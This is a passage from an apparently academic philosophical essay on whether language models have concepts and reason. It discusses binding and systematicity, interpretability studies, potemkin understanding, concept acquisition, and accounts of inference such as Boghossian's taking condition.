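The simplest way to combine vectors is to add them. Suppose "loves" is (1, 1), "Jerry" is (2, 1) and "Paul" is (1, 3). The sum for "Jerry loves Paul" is (4, 5), and so is the sum for "Paul loves Jerry", because the order of addition makes no difference. The sum depends on which concepts are combined but not on who loves whom.

One could separate the two thoughts by adding different vectors for Jerry as the one who loves and Jerry as the one who is loved. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that this leaves systematicity unexplained, because if the two vectors are unrelated, a system could easily have one and lack the other.

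In 1988 Paul Smolensky proposed a solution that keeps a single vector for Jerry. In Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, each position in a structure, such as the lover or the loved, is a role with its own vector, and whatever occupies the role is its filler. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector, an operation called the tensor product. One then adds up the bindings. Let the lover role be (1, 1) and the loved role (1, −1), and leave out the verb, which is the same in both thoughts:

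| | Jerry loves Paul | Paul loves Jerry |
|---|---|---|
| Lover | Jerry: (2, 2, 1, 1) | Paul: (1, 1, 3, 3) |
| Loved | Paul: (1, −1, 3, −3) | Jerry: (2, −2, 1, −1) |
| Sum | (3, 1, 4, −2) | (3, −1, 4, 2) |

The sums now differ, and one can recover the fillers from them. Averaging the first two numbers and then the last two gives the lover, which is (2, 1), or Jerry, for the first thought and (1, 3), or Paul, for the second. Subtracting the second number of each pair from the first and halving the result gives the loved.

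Recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors with two entries allow only two such roles. With more roles than entries, the fillers interfere with one another, and recovery becomes less accurate as roles are added. Smolensky considered this gradual decline an advantage over reserving a separate block of units for each role, which works perfectly until the blocks run out and then fails completely. Similar roles, such as lover and admirer, can also have similar vectors, so what a network learns about one may carry over to the other.

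Binding two vectors of 1,000 entries this way produces a million numbers. Piantadosi and colleagues describe a related but more compact method, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. To find where Lyndon Johnson was born, for example, one can bind Virginia to George Washington and Texas to Johnson, add the results, and divide by the vector for Johnson. This gives the vector for Texas plus some noise, but Texas can still be identified if the vectors are long. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that critics say both methods get the similarities between combined concepts wrong.

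Tensor products show that a network *could* be systematic, since a system that can form the first sum in the table already has every vector it needs for the second. But a network doesn't have to be systematic, because training might equally produce two unrelated vectors for Jerry. Several networks from this period appeared to meet the challenge, including Smolensky's, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged that it was generally unclear whether they did. Researchers have to look inside a particular network to find out which solution it has learned.

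### How trained models keep track of who did what

The example above ignored that a transformer computes a separate activation for each token, and so need not fit a whole thought into one vector. The model still has to record which activations belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this mainly in LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta. They told the model, for instance, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each lives in. The model could not have memorised the answers, because the link between Alice and France existed only in the prompt.

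"How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?" proposes that the model adds a kind of tag, called a binding ID vector, to each activation. If the prompt pairs Alice with France and Bob with Thailand, "Alice" and "France" get one tag, and "Bob" and "Thailand" get another. To answer a question about Bob's country, the model selects the country whose tag matches his.

To test this, they estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over hundreds of prompts. They then added the difference to the activation at the first country and subtracted it from the activation at the second, which should swap the tags but leave the countries unchanged. The model then answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The share of answers that fitted the original text fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. When they also swapped the people's tags, the two changes cancelled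 out and the share returned to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The tags seem largely independent of the things they mark, as free combination requires. In a version with three people, the model was right 88 per cent of the time with tags estimated from the same task and 80 per cent with tags from a task about fruit. Guessing would give 33 per cent. But the smaller models in the study did not use such tags, and the researchers found a different mechanism on one question-answering task.

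Tags are a different solution from tensor products, and they work only because the activations stay separate. Adding the four activations together would give the same total no matter which country had which tag.

Later work suggests that this picture is too simple for longer texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with between 2 and 72 billion weights on lists of up to 20 groups of linked words. It distinguished three ways of finding an answer, and one of its examples shows how to tell them apart. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers ran the model on the second text, copied the activation at the last token and pasted it into the run on the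 first.

If that activation means "the second pair in the list", the model should now answer "jam". If it means "whatever goes with Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it points directly to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie". The models gave all three answers. Near the beginning and end of a 20-item list, the answer depended almost entirely on position. In the middle, position determined the answer only about 20 per cent of the time, because the position signal had spread to neighbouring places, and the models relied more on the other two methods. A simulation that mixed all three methods closely matched the models' predictions.

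A symbol system would look up the right pair in the same way wherever the pair occurred. These models use overlapping and partly unreliable methods, which together may still give the right answer. The mixture matters for the generality constraint only if it leaves the model unable to form some combinations.

### The filler-role account

The linear representation hypothesis treats an activation as a sum of feature directions. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, object that such a sum cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1 unless there is a separate feature for every number in every position. They apply Smolensky's idea to current models, proposing that activations are sums of filler-role bindings, passed through one further linear map.

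They tested this on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. For each model they fitted an equation that computes an activation from the subject, the verb and the object. In models designed to produce a single vector for a whole sentence, the equation accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation in the vectors. In three language models, it accounted for over 60 per cent of the variation in the activation at the full stop. The equation therefore doesn't capture a good deal of a language model's activation at that point.

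To check whether the structure affects what a model writes, Zhang and McCoy used prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". In an ordinary patching experiment, a researcher would replace an activation with one from the same prompt with "actor" in place of "linguist", and see whether the model writes "actor". Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the change by swapping the filler of the subject role in their equation. Across layers and token positions, the calculated edits had almost exactly the same effects as the ordinary ones.

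The close fit doesn't by itself rule out the unrelated vectors that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to. In the patching experiment, the equation gave each word a vector of 128 entries, although the sentences used only 82 different nouns and verbs. With so many entries, the equation could fit just as well even if the vectors for "linguist" as subject and "linguist" as object were unrelated. In a smaller, exploratory test that is more relevant, Zhang and McCoy left some pairings of word and role out when fitting the equation, and it still worked for those pairings. That would be hard to explain if a word's vectors in different roles had nothing in common.

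The result covers one simple sentence pattern, and the researchers chose the roles themselves. It doesn't show that the same roles organise a model's activations for a paragraph, or for a sentence that contains another sentence.

### Combinations missing from the training data

The experiments described so far used familiar words in ordinary sentences. To test whether a network can go beyond its training data, researchers train it on artificial data with certain combinations removed. Millière and Buckner review this work. Most of it dates from before 2025 and concerns small networks, not commercial chatbots.

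Transformers were nearly perfect at lexical generalisation, in which a known word fills a new place in a known structure. For example, if "hedgehog" occurred in the training sentences only as a subject, as in "The hedgehog ate", they could still work out who did what to whom in "The girl saw the hedgehog". They failed almost completely at structural generalisation, which requires a new structure. If phrases such as "on the table" described only grammatical objects in the training sentences, as in "The girl saw the cake on the table", the transformers could not interpret "The cake on the table fell".

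In 2024, researchers found that the format of the test caused many of these failures, which had looked like proof that transformers learn sentence patterns and not rules. If phrases like "on the table" always come late in the training sentences, a network can learn to expect them there without learning what they attach to. When the researchers removed such accidental patterns from the training data without changing the meanings, standard transformers did much better, though not perfectly. A 2025 study by Ahuja and colleagues also found that models trained only on text in which subjects and verbs were adjacent could still match them correctly in new structures, where many words came between them.

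In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published a method for training this ability directly. It gives a transformer a long series of small invented languages, each with its own words and rules, so that it learns to work out a new language from a few examples. If "zup" means jump, "zup blick" means jump twice and "wif" means turn, the network should work out that "wif blick" means turn twice. On new tasks of this kind, it was as accurate as people and made similar mistakes.

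Critics replied that its success was brittle. It failed on trivial variations of structures it had learned, its accuracy depended on which word was assigned to which meaning, and it couldn't handle more repetitions than its training had included. The dependence on particular words is the most damaging finding, because someone who understands "blick" as "twice" shouldn't be affected by whether "wif" or "zup" means "turn".

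### Guaranteed or typical combination

Millière and Buckner think the dispute over Lake and Baroni's network depends on whether it should match an ideal symbol system, where concepts can always be combined, or real people, who aren't always systematic. Lake and Baroni compared their network with people, and imitating human mistakes counted in its favour.

People fail to understand some grammatical sentences made of familiar parts. Hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this to limited memory rather than limited knowledge of the language. People easily understand "This is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also nests one clause inside another. More time or a pencil and paper often helps with difficult sentences, though neither teaches the reader any grammar.

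If that defence is fair for people, it should be fair for models too. A language model's closest equivalent to pencil and paper is writing out intermediate steps. If doing so lets a model get right a combination it had got wrong, the earlier failure looks more like a shortage of working memory than a missing concept.

Evans required a thinker to have the conceptual resources for each combination, but not to use them correctly every time. A high average score can't show whether a system meets this requirement. Suppose two systems are each tested on 100 pairs of lover and loved, and each gets 95 right. One makes occasional slips, on different pairs each time. The other always fails on the same five pairs, in which Paul is the lover, although it understands other sentences about Paul and about loving. The first system may meet Evans's requirement, but the second does not.

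Human beings appear to meet this version of the constraint for simple thoughts. Nobody seems to have found a speaker who can think that Jerry loves Paul but can't think that Paul loves Jerry. Since people don't handle every grammatical combination flawlessly, it would be unreasonable to demand that of a model. Camp's version is weaker, since it requires many combinations but not all.

A transformer's design doesn't guarantee systematicity, since the model can't combine anything before training, and training could leave gaps. But a model that became systematic through training would satisfy Evans's constraint, because the constraint concerns what a thinker can think, not whether its design made that inevitable.

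By this standard, the blurring that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in long lists is a fairly mild problem, since it depends on where a pair comes in the list. Lake and Baroni's network was sensitive to particular words, which is more serious. The binding experiments are good evidence that large language models can freely combine familiar people, places and objects in short, simple texts. It is much harder to tell how they would handle a new structure, because nobody knows exactly which structures occur in the trillions of words they learned from.

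## Whether models apply and learn concepts consistently

Researchers can't search a model's training text for every sentence structure, but they can ask the model to define, recognise or use a concept and count its mistakes. Interpreting that count requires distinguishing competence, what a thinker is able to do, from performance, what she does on a particular occasion. Someone who can multiply may get 47 × 86 wrong because she is distracted, and a correct answer may come from someone who can't multiply but has seen the answer before.

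Success is therefore good evidence of competence only if a system without the competence would probably have failed. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) argues that a test for machines is no good if a system can pass it without the mechanism in question. A system can also fail despite having the competence. Wu cites Millière and Rathkopf, who distinguish lacking a capacity from failing because the task also demands something else. For example, a model that writes a bad haiku may know what a haiku is but be poor at counting syllables, since it receives tokens rather than sounds.

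### Finding the word for a description

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a reverse dictionary task, in which models had to supply the word that matched a description. Each prompt listed example descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the matching word, and ended with a new description and an arrow. A model should answer "moon" to both "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky".

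The main model was a version of Llama 3 70B trained only to predict text. In the main test, it had to name 1,854 everyday objects from their descriptions, and an answer counted only if it exactly matched the object's name or a listed synonym. Accuracy rose from about 80 per cent with one example in the prompt to about 89 per cent with 24. The researchers found similar trends in 66 other models, and Llama gave consistent results when they reworded the descriptions. Shuffling the words of a description changed Llama's answers, so it was not relying on keywords alone.

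Xu and colleagues then used the model's activation at the final arrow, in the second-to-last layer, to predict human judgments. In one dataset, people had looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The researchers found the two objects with the most similar activations and took the remaining object as the model's choice. The model's choice matched the human choice 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing and 43 per cent for ordinary word vectors. Because people disagreed with one another, the highest achievable score was about 68 per cent. The researchers also assigned each of 962 objects to the category with the nearest average activation, and 91 per cent of these assignments were correct.

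People can also rank things on a scale, such as animals by size or by speed. To imitate this, the researchers subtracted the activation for a very small animal from the activation for a very large one and measured how far along this direction the other animals lay. Across 52 combinations of a category and a feature, the median correlation between these positions and people's ratings was 0.82. The worst result was for the age of clothing.

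The odd-one-out predictions were wrong most often when people had chosen by colour or texture. This is a real gap, but people blind from birth also differ from sighted people in what they know about colour, and we don't usually conclude that they lack the concept of a lemon.

The study is strong evidence that a model's activations contain much of what people know about everyday things, but weaker evidence that the model uses this knowledge consistently. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models don't necessarily use these representations when they write ordinary text. The word "moon" must also have appeared many times in the training data, so the task mostly tests whether the model can identify a familiar concept from a description.

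### The Potemkin argument

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that it is a mistake to take a good definition as a sign that a language model understands a concept, although people normally accept one as a sign that someone does.

1. To understand a concept is to judge correctly everything that might count as a definition or an example of it.
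2. Nobody can check all of these judgments, so examiners ask a few questions.
3. A few questions are enough for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of regular ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.
4. Examiners can therefore find a small set of questions, called a keystone, that nobody with one of these misunderstandings gets entirely right.
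5. A system that can misunderstand the concept in some other way might get the whole keystone right.
6. So passing the test shows that a system understands the concept only if the misunderstandings open to that system would also make it fail.

The table gives an invented example, with the answers of someone who understands haikus, two people who don't, and a model.

| | Is "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" a correct definition? | Is this unrhymed 5-7-5 poem a haiku? | Is this unrhymed 5-8-5 poem a haiku? |
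|---|---|---|---|
| Understands haikus | yes | yes | no |
| Thinks the middle line has 8 syllables | no | no | yes |
| Thinks haikus must rhyme | no | no | no |
| Model | yes | no | yes |

If people misunderstand haikus only in these two ways, the definition question is a keystone by itself, because both confused people get it wrong. The model answers it correctly but then misjudges both poems. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

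"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" says that a keystone is a valid test for models if models and people can misunderstand a concept in exactly the same ways. This condition is stronger than the argument needs. The test would still work if a model had very strange misunderstandings, provided that each one led to a wrong answer on at least one of the keystone's questions.

Ordinary exam scores still have some value under this argument. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that gets 95 per cent on one sample of exam questions should get about 95 per cent on another sample of the same kind. But we usually want to know more than how a model will do on similar questions. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) suggests that people look for understanding in one another because it helps them decide whom to trust with cases beyond those already tested.

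### Right definitions, wrong examples

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to find out whether real models behave like the one in the table. The 32 concepts came from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, and included slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. They also had to say whether something was an example of a concept, produce examples that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

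Models that had defined a concept correctly still got about 28 per cent of classifications wrong, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also failed 40 per cent of the time both when producing examples and when editing them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at producing examples, with 23 per cent wrong, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62 per cent. These figures for single models are rough because each model produced only about one example per concept.

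In one case GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. But when asked to complete a poem, it put "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out", even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the two words don't rhyme. The model had both the definition and the information about sounds but failed to use them together, so ignorance of how the words sound can't explain the mistake.

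The researchers also tested whether each model's responses were consistent. They had the model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example. GPT-4o's responses conflicted about 32 per cent of the time. The rate was under 2 per cent for o3-mini, a model trained to work through intermediate steps before answering.

On another test, o3-mini did much worse. Each model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, wrote a correct answer and a slightly wrong answer to each, and then graded the answers. The models rejected answers they had written as correct, or accepted answers they had written as wrong, about 31 per cent of the time, and o3-mini did so 33 per cent of the time. Claude, for instance, wrote that two people are third cousins if the grandfather of one person's father and the grandfather of the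 other person's mother were brothers, then rejected this correct answer.

Mancoridis and colleagues treat this result as a minimum rate of misunderstanding, because either the answer or the grade must be wrong. But a mistake need not come from misunderstanding the concept, since someone who knows what a third cousin is can still lose count of the generations.

### Whether people do the same

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. It points out that Mancoridis and colleagues have no human scores to compare with the models'. They give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they chose the examples themselves and did not give the tasks to people.

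The post's author also objects that the published figures look worse than they are. The paper reports a classification failure rate of 0.55, which is double the share of wrong answers, so that guessing scores 1. The objection is reasonable, but the post's author also halves the rates for producing and editing examples, which the researchers apparently had not doubled. Even at these lower rates, the post's author doubts that people would fail as often, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

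If people often define concepts they can't apply, then a definition isn't a keystone for people either. That would refute a premise of the study, but it wouldn't make definitions a better test for models. The researchers also tried adding questions to the keystone, counting just the concepts for which a model had also classified several examples correctly. The model did only modestly better on ten further questions about those concepts.

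The argument's first step is more doubtful because it requires someone who understands a concept to judge every case correctly. By that standard hardly anyone understands the sunk cost fallacy, and the researchers had to settle some labels by majority vote among behavioural scientists. Burge's patient misapplied the concept of arthritis but still seemed to have the concept. The failure rates show that these models applied many concepts unevenly, but not how uneven a model's use of a concept must be before the model lacks it.

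Developers have also replaced the models tested since then, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a 2026 model would fail. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a related weakness from a different test, in which models had to spot definitions that the researchers had falsified. No model spotted the fault in 69 of them. One was a definition of "conversational" that omitted that the interaction is between a user and a system. The paper acknowledges that people would also find such omissions hard to notice.

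### Categories and their typical members

Models might apply concepts unevenly because of how they arrange items within a category. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, including Rosch's ratings of how typical each item is. The researchers sorted each model's vectors into clusters and scored their agreement with the human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average score was about 0.45 for embeddings and 0.55 for the best layer of activations. Word2vec, a much older and simpler model, did about as well.

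The models matched people much less closely on typicality. If a word's closeness to its category name measures typicality, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most of the models that generate text, the correlation between closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. It reached 0.38 for BERT, an older and smaller model trained to fill gaps in sentences.

Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off between compression and detail, which they measure like this:

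L = I(X; C) + β × D

I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is, D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category, and β is the weight on D. A lower L is better. Suppose β is 1 and four items lie on a line, with a robin at 0, a sparrow at 1, a chair at 9 and a table at 10. Putting all four in one category gives 0 bits and a D of 20.5, so L is 20.5. Giving each its own category gives 2 bits and a D of 0, so L is 2. Putting the birds in one category and the furniture in another gives 1 bit and a D of 0.25, so L is 1.25, the lowest of the three.

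The models' clusters always had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep distinctions that look inefficient but help them think flexibly. But the comparison favours the models, because the researchers made the clusters with k-means, which works by reducing the squared distances in D. The people who supplied the human categories were not trying to reduce those distances, so their categories would probably have had a higher L however people think.

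The result about typicality doesn't depend on this comparison, but it covers only typicality as measured from the models' vectors. Shani and colleagues did not ask the models which birds are typical, and they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose vectors they couldn't access. Xu and colleagues found that activations matched human ratings of size, speed and other features well when the prompt supplied some context. A model might therefore have information about typicality that the distance between "robin" and "bird" doesn't reveal. Even a model without such information could have the concept of a bird, if typicality is part of a thinker's conception of birds but not part of what makes it a conception of birds.

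### Applying a concept and acquiring one

These studies mostly test concepts that had already appeared in the models' training data. Wu argues that even perfect results on such tests would not show that a system can acquire a new concept.

Wu's main example is the pair of systems mentioned earlier, which share a map of six places. Only one of them can turn reports about another network into a new map. The other keeps its old map, although the reports cover all 15 possible passages between six places and so provide enough information. Both systems find routes by checking the neighbours of the starting place, then the neighbours of those neighbours, and so on, which always yields a shortest route if there is one. They can therefore answer questions that nobody has asked before, and more or harder questions about the old network could never have revealed the difference between them. The system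 that can't make a new map may have learned its old one in the normal way and then lost the ability to learn.

The same gap can open up between applying a rule for a category and finding one. In Wu's second example, devices may have a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge. Suppose a learner knows that a device belongs to some category if it meets one particular condition out of these six, but not which one:

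- It is charged and has a trigger.
- It is charged and has a trigger, a gate or both.
- It has a trigger but lacks a shield.
- It lacks a shield and has a trigger, a gate or both.
- It is charged but lacks a shield.
- It has two or more of these three things: a trigger, a gate and a charge.

The learner hears that a device with everything except a trigger belongs to the category. Only the second and last conditions allow this. She then hears that a device with just a trigger and a gate does not belong, which rules out the last condition and leaves only the second. She can now classify the other 14 possible devices. Another system might apply any of the six conditions perfectly once someone has stated it, yet be unable to work one out from examples. Wu counts this as a kind of acquisition, because the system gains something new from the statement, but not as evidence that it can learn from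 examples.

The argument shows only that a system can have one of the abilities without the other. It gives no reason to think that any particular language model resembles the system that keeps its old map, and good evidence about how a model learns could show that the model doesn't.

### New concepts in the prompt

The simplest way to teach a model something new is to define it in the prompt, but a familiar meaning can interfere. Xu and colleagues put a misleading example in some prompts, such as a description of the moon followed by an arbitrary letter, and then asked about the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the letter. As they added correct examples for other words, it increasingly gave the ordinary word. This shows that the model responded to the pattern across all the examples. But the letter could also have been a new name for the moon, which the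 model dropped in favour of the name it knew.

In studies that Wu reviews, other researchers replaced the definition of a concept the model already had and tested whether its judgments about particular instances changed to match. If someone redefines "vehicle" to exclude bicycles, for example, the model should stop calling a tandem a vehicle. One study reported difficulty getting such changes to carry over to particular instances. A later one reported better results from supplying the new information in the prompt.

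Learning from examples is harder to test, because the model may have already learned the rule in training. The experiment with rotated colour codes described earlier avoided this problem. The model scored above chance but was wrong more than half the time. Lake and Baroni's network did much better with invented words, but only after training designed for that purpose.

When a model fails to learn a rule from examples, it may have failed to find the rule or failed to apply it. Wu describes a 2024 study by Qiu and colleagues that separated these failures by having a model propose rules and a conventional program apply them. ARC puzzles give a few pairs of input and output grids and ask for the output for a new input. Some systems for solving them similarly have a model write candidate programs, then run the programs on the examples and use one that fits. Wu thinks success by such a system is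 evidence that it acquired a rule from examples, but credits the whole system rather than the model alone.

A model's weights don't change while it reads a prompt, but this doesn't rule out learning. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that attention can do something equivalent to training on the examples in a prompt by changing the model's activations. They studied simple problems of predicting one number from others, so this may not be how a large model learns a new word.

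What a model learns from examples in its input normally lasts only as long as they remain there. If it works out the rule for a category in one conversation, it has to work it out again in the next, unless someone saves the rule and includes it in the new prompt. In that case, the model gets the concept from a description, even though it wrote the description itself.

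## What separates reasoning from search

A system can find rules by search, writing candidate programs and keeping one that fits the examples. Whether such a system also reasons depends on what reasoning is, which is as disputed as what concepts are.

### States, operators and guides

A search has a set of states, operators that turn one state into another, and a test for whether a state is the goal. Most searches also have a guide to which step to try next. For a keypad lock with a six-digit code, a state is the digits entered so far, the operators are the ten keys, and the goal test is whether the door opens. Ten options at each of six steps give 10⁶, or 1,000,000, candidate paths. A guide, such as a smudged note that narrows each digit to two options, would leave only 2⁶, or 64.

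A guide can also discard the right option. If it has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the right digit at each step, the chance of keeping the correct code through all six steps is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The search is then over 15,000 times shorter but fails almost half the time.

Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, proposed that intelligent problem solving is search of this kind. Their heuristic search hypothesis holds that a system that works with symbols solves a problem by generating symbolic structures and modifying them until one is a solution. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that guides the search. They applied this idea to the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* of how anyone can look for something they don't know, or recognise it when they find it. They answered that a person can know how to test a solution without knowing how to produce one.

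Newell and Simon thought intelligence consists in extracting information from a problem and using it to avoid search. They did not think more search meant more intelligence. If solutions are scattered at random, as the codes of a good lock are, one person can do better than another only by luck. A faulty lock that clicked at each correct digit and ignored wrong ones would open after at most 60 presses, but only for someone who noticed and used the clicks.

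Newell and Simon gave the example of a simple equation, such as 5*x* + 2 = 3*x* + 10. Someone could solve it by trying numbers until one worked. Someone who knows algebra instead subtracts 3*x* from both sides, subtracts 2, and divides by 2 to get *x* = 4. Each step removes a difference between the equation and the form "*x* = a number", and no step has to be undone. Newell and Simon still counted this as search, in a tree with only one branch. They also observed that chess grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches, while some programs of the time examined a million or more. They doubted that brute force would ever be a promising way to play good chess, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion with the help of a search that covered around 200 million positions a second.

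### The argument from efficiency

The view that efficient search is reasoning rests on a short argument:

1. Reasoning is reaching a solution through steps chosen because they lead there.
2. Efficient search reaches a solution through steps chosen because they lead there.
3. So efficient search is reasoning.

It has some appeal because it explains why solving the equation by algebra looks more like reasoning than trying one number after another does. It also lets us judge a machine by how it solves problems, without asking whether the machine is conscious.

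Evolution also finds solutions efficiently, but it doesn't reason. In 1986 the biologist Richard Dawkins described a program that started with 28 random characters, copied them repeatedly with occasional errors, and kept whichever copy was closest to a line from *Hamlet*. With 27 possible characters in each place, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible strings, yet the program found the line in 41 to 64 generations. Dawkins pointed out that real evolution has no distant target like this. But even though the program kept changes because they brought the string closer to a goal, nobody would say it was reasoning.

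One could reply that neither the program nor evolution chooses its steps. The errors occur whether or not they help, and selection only sorts the results. On this stricter reading, a searcher chooses a step because it leads to the solution only if something about where the step leads explains why the searcher took it. This makes the first premise more plausible but the second doubtful, since what guides a search may be only a stored association. A rat may turn left at a junction because it found food after turning left in the past. Newell and Simon estimated that a chess master recognises about 50,000 board patterns, each linked to suitable moves. Such links can greatly shorten a search even if nothing in the player works out where the moves lead.

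The argument therefore depends on an ambiguity in "because". Dawkins's program reasons if it is enough that a step helped, or that similar steps helped before. But if the searcher has to work out or appreciate where the step leads, efficiency alone doesn't show that it did.

Some reasoning also involves no search. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) gives the example of someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. This person doesn't generate alternatives or test them against a goal. If we called this a search with a single branch, as Newell and Simon did with the equation, almost any train of thought would be a search and the word would mean very little.

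Reasoning does not have to be efficient either. A student who checks an argument with four variables by writing out all 16 rows of a truth table is reasoning, even if a cleverer student would need only two lines. Reasoning seems to depend on how one step is related to the next rather than on how much work a search avoids, which is what efficiency measures.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

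Boghossian asks what makes a transition between thoughts an inference, beyond the first thought causing the second. He imagines a depressed man in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. However directly the first thought causes the second, the man hasn't inferred anything. Boghossian's answer is the taking condition. To infer, a thinker must take her premises to support her conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because she takes them to support it.

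The condition explains why some inferences seem impossible. The axioms of arithmetic entail Fermat's Last Theorem, but an ordinary person who has never seen the proof can't infer the theorem from the axioms, however reckless she is, because she can't see them as supporting it. The condition also distinguishes a mathematician's inference from a scientist's inference from data. If someone points out that the premises make the conclusion probable but don't guarantee it, that should worry the mathematician but needn't worry the scientist.

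The difficulty is to say what taking is. If it is a belief, it threatens to start a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. Suppose someone accepts two premises:

- A: It rained last night.
- B: If it rained last night, the streets are wet.

To conclude Z, that the streets are wet, she must also believe C, that if A and B are true, so is Z. If C is another premise, she must also believe D, that if A, B and C are true, so is Z. D then becomes a fourth premise, which requires another belief of the same kind, and so on, so she never gets to Z.

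She might believe C in the background without using it as a premise. But as Boghossian points out, a premise differs from a background belief because the conclusion is based on it, and the original question was what it is to base a conclusion on something. A belief about support also seems too sophisticated for some reasoners. Luke, a child playing hide-and-seek, sees Drew's bicycle against a tree. He thinks Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind the tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke appears to be reasoning, though he may have no concept of a premise or of one proposition following from another. The example also poses a problem for the philosopher Philip Pettit's argument that robots of a certain kind cannot reason because they can't ask themselves whether propositions are consistent.

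Boghossian considers whether taking could be a matter of following a rule, such as modus ponens, which leads from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" to *q*. Someone might have a rule of answering every email immediately. To follow it, she notices that an email has arrived, recalls that the rule calls for a reply, and concludes that she should reply, which is itself an inference. If all inference is rule-following, and all rule-following includes an inference, there is another regress and nobody can ever begin to infer. Appealing to a mere disposition to move from the premises to the conclusion doesn't help, since the depressed man has a disposition too. Boghossian ends up treating rule-following as something that cannot be analysed further.

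In a reply, Wright (2012) agrees that automatic processes outside a thinker's awareness could not satisfy the taking condition, but concludes that we should drop the condition. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, tries to keep it in a weaker form. Melis thinks the regress arises whenever taking is an attitude towards the proposition that the premises support the conclusion, whether that attitude is a belief or an intuition. Melis proposes replacing the attitude with certain dispositions and a feeling.

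Melis illustrates the dispositions with Sam, who infers from Barcelona's win that Real Madrid lost. This is a good reason because the teams were playing each other. But Sam dislikes Real Madrid so much that she would have drawn the same conclusion from almost anything. Someone who takes her premises to support her conclusion would not have drawn it from premises that gave it no reasonable support, and would give it up if she stopped believing a premise and had no other reason to believe it.

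The feeling is a sense that a step is right or uncertain. In one type of experiment, people and other animals sorted images into dense and sparse patterns, earning a reward for right answers and a penalty for wrong ones. When they could also skip an image without penalty, they mostly skipped the borderline ones, as if they sensed their own uncertainty. Such a feeling isn't a claim about what follows from what, so it adds no premise. Melis acknowledges that it is a fallible guide, and that people may feel as certain about the fallacy of concluding *p* from *q* and "if *p* then *q*" as they do about modus ponens. The depressed man might feel certain about his transition too, so it seems to be mainly the dispositions that separate inference from mere causation. Researchers can also test for such dispositions without knowing what the reasoner feels.

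### Logical rules in the architecture

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, stop Carroll's regress by dropping the requirement that a thinker represent the rule at all. They define a bare inferential transition as a step from one mental state to another in which

- both states have parts arranged as in a sentence,
- a logical rule built into the system's architecture leads from states with the structure of the first to states with the structure of the second, and
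- nothing else intervenes to cause the step.

A rule is built into a system if, whenever the system has a representation that fits the "if" part, it produces one that fits the "then" part, unless something breaks down or interferes. Such a system follows modus ponens because of how it is constructed, so it needs no belief about modus ponens that could become another premise. To count as inference, the process must also follow a logical rule. A fixed routine that leads from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" doesn't qualify, because the routine is about rain, not the form of the thoughts.

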